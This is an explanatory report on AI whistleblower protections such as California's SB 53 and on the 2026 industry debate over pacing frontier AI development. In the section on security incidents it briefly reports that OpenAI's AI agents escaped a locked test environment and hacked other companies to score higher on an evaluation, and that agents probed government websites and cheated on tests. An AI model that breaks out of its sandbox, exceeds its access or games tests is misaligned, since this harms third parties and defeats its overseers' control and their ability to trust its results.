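California enacted the most relevant protection in September 2025 as part of SB 53, its frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026. A developer may not punish certain employees who report a breach of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who files a report monthly updates on their response.

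The engineer who learned of the skipped test could report it to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with authority over the matter. But SB 53 protects her only if her job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A colleague on the sales team who heard the same thing would have to rely on ordinary employment law. SB 53 also doesn't protect the engineer if she goes to a newspaper, so it meets much of the second demand of 2024 but little of the third and fourth.

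The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the act. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect staff, including contractors, who report dangers from AI to the government or their employer, even if no other law forbids the conduct they report.

SB 53 became law 15 months after the right to warn letter and addresses some of the same complaints. The letter may have influenced the law, but the law's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, was already working on AI safety bills when the letter appeared.

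### What followed Pacing the Frontier

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement on the day it came out. Anthropic said that its research, published in June, had pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said it expected that the world would need to pace AI's advance "at some point in the future." Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply to CNN.

On 3 September five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California went further. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate it together, and outsiders could verify that they kept to it. The legislators did not want the framework to replace government action, but they thought AI was moving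 too fast to wait for that.

Nine days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg, whose chief scientist at Meta had signed the July statement, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

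President Trump refused, saying on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promising on 29 September never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and the Associated Press reported. Also on 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord would let companies check their safety measures but gave nobody the power to slow them down.

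Trump's summit with Xi Jinping produced the closest thing to the international effort that the signatories had requested. On 25 September the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China on superintelligence, according to Axios. Governments could use such talks to develop tools for pacing, but holding them does not commit either side to slowing down. In October, current and recently departed AI company staff raised their concerns at a New York City Council hearing, KSAT reported.

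### The letter's effects and the effects of the security incidents

A week before the letter came out, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. That disclosure, as well as the letter, may have contributed to what happened next.

Altman said OpenAI paused training in July because of the breach, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September, and the Associated Press linked the second pause to agents that had probed American government websites. The five legislators also cited AI agents that had cheated on tests and hacked companies, and did not mention the letter.

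Anthropic had argued for pacing in June, before the breach and the letter, so its support owed little to either. The signatories may have taken the idea from Anthropic, where almost half of them worked.

The letter's clearest effect was on OpenAI's public position, since the company issued its endorsement in direct response. The letter probably also spread the language of pacing. The legislators wrote of initiatives to "pace the frontier of AI development", and Amodei used nearly the same words as his title. "Pace" was a useful word because people who would never sign a call for a pause could accept it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because he hoped the statement would create "common knowledge", meaning that each company's staff would know that their rivals were worried too, and that the rivals knew the same about them. Such knowledge makes it less risky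 to propose a joint slowdown, but its effect on any particular decision is hard to trace.

### Signatories who keep building

Critics can fairly ask why people who fear losing control of AI continue to build it. Nate Soares of MIRI said that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and others put it above 90 per cent, and that if engineers disagreed in this way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. He welcomed the statement as progress but thought it was far from candid.

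The signatories usually answer that stopping alone would not help. Even if two companies would both prefer a slow, careful race to a fast one, whichever slows down loses customers to the other and lets it set the pace, so each keeps racing whatever its rival does. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who called the race "deadly", wrote that no one was willing to stop unilaterally. Another signatory, Geoff Penington, raised the problem that an agreement between competitors to hold back their products may break antitrust law. The companies therefore can't easily settle this in private, which is a good reason to involve the government.

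That answer is only a partial excuse, because OpenAI paused training alone in July, without an agreement and without losing its place among the leading companies. A short pause is therefore possible when a company is frightened enough. Staff also have power that they did not use. One resignation barely slows a company of thousands, but a tenth of Anthropic's workforce could have disrupted its work by refusing certain projects together. The statement does not commit its signatories to doing so. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed it, resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested.

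### Whether the endorsements served the companies

A company may also endorse pacing because it expects to profit. Rules written while Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead could make it harder for others to catch up, and a warning about AI that outruns human control also advertises how powerful their products are. Anthropic had other commercial reasons to want limits on competitors. Shortly before the statement came out, it had stayed off a public letter supporting open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, and called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", as Willison describes. (Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another.)

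Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, saw the range of signatories as a sign of real alarm. He told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that strong agreement among bitter rivals was a warning to take seriously. Meta's chief scientist signed, although companies that are behind would gain little from rules that kept them there. A limit on the most advanced development would also restrict the leading companies first, and they have the most revenue to lose from a delayed model.

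The endorsements required almost nothing of the companies, because they supported tools that did not exist for a slowdown with no date. Promising to admit outside evaluators is a bigger commitment, since evaluators may find things a company would rather hide. OpenAI's pauses delayed its work, but after its agents had attacked other companies it also had legal and commercial reasons to stop. The legislators' framework would test companies' motives more rigorously, because a company that joined would have to let outsiders verify that it had slowed down even when its rivals were close behind.
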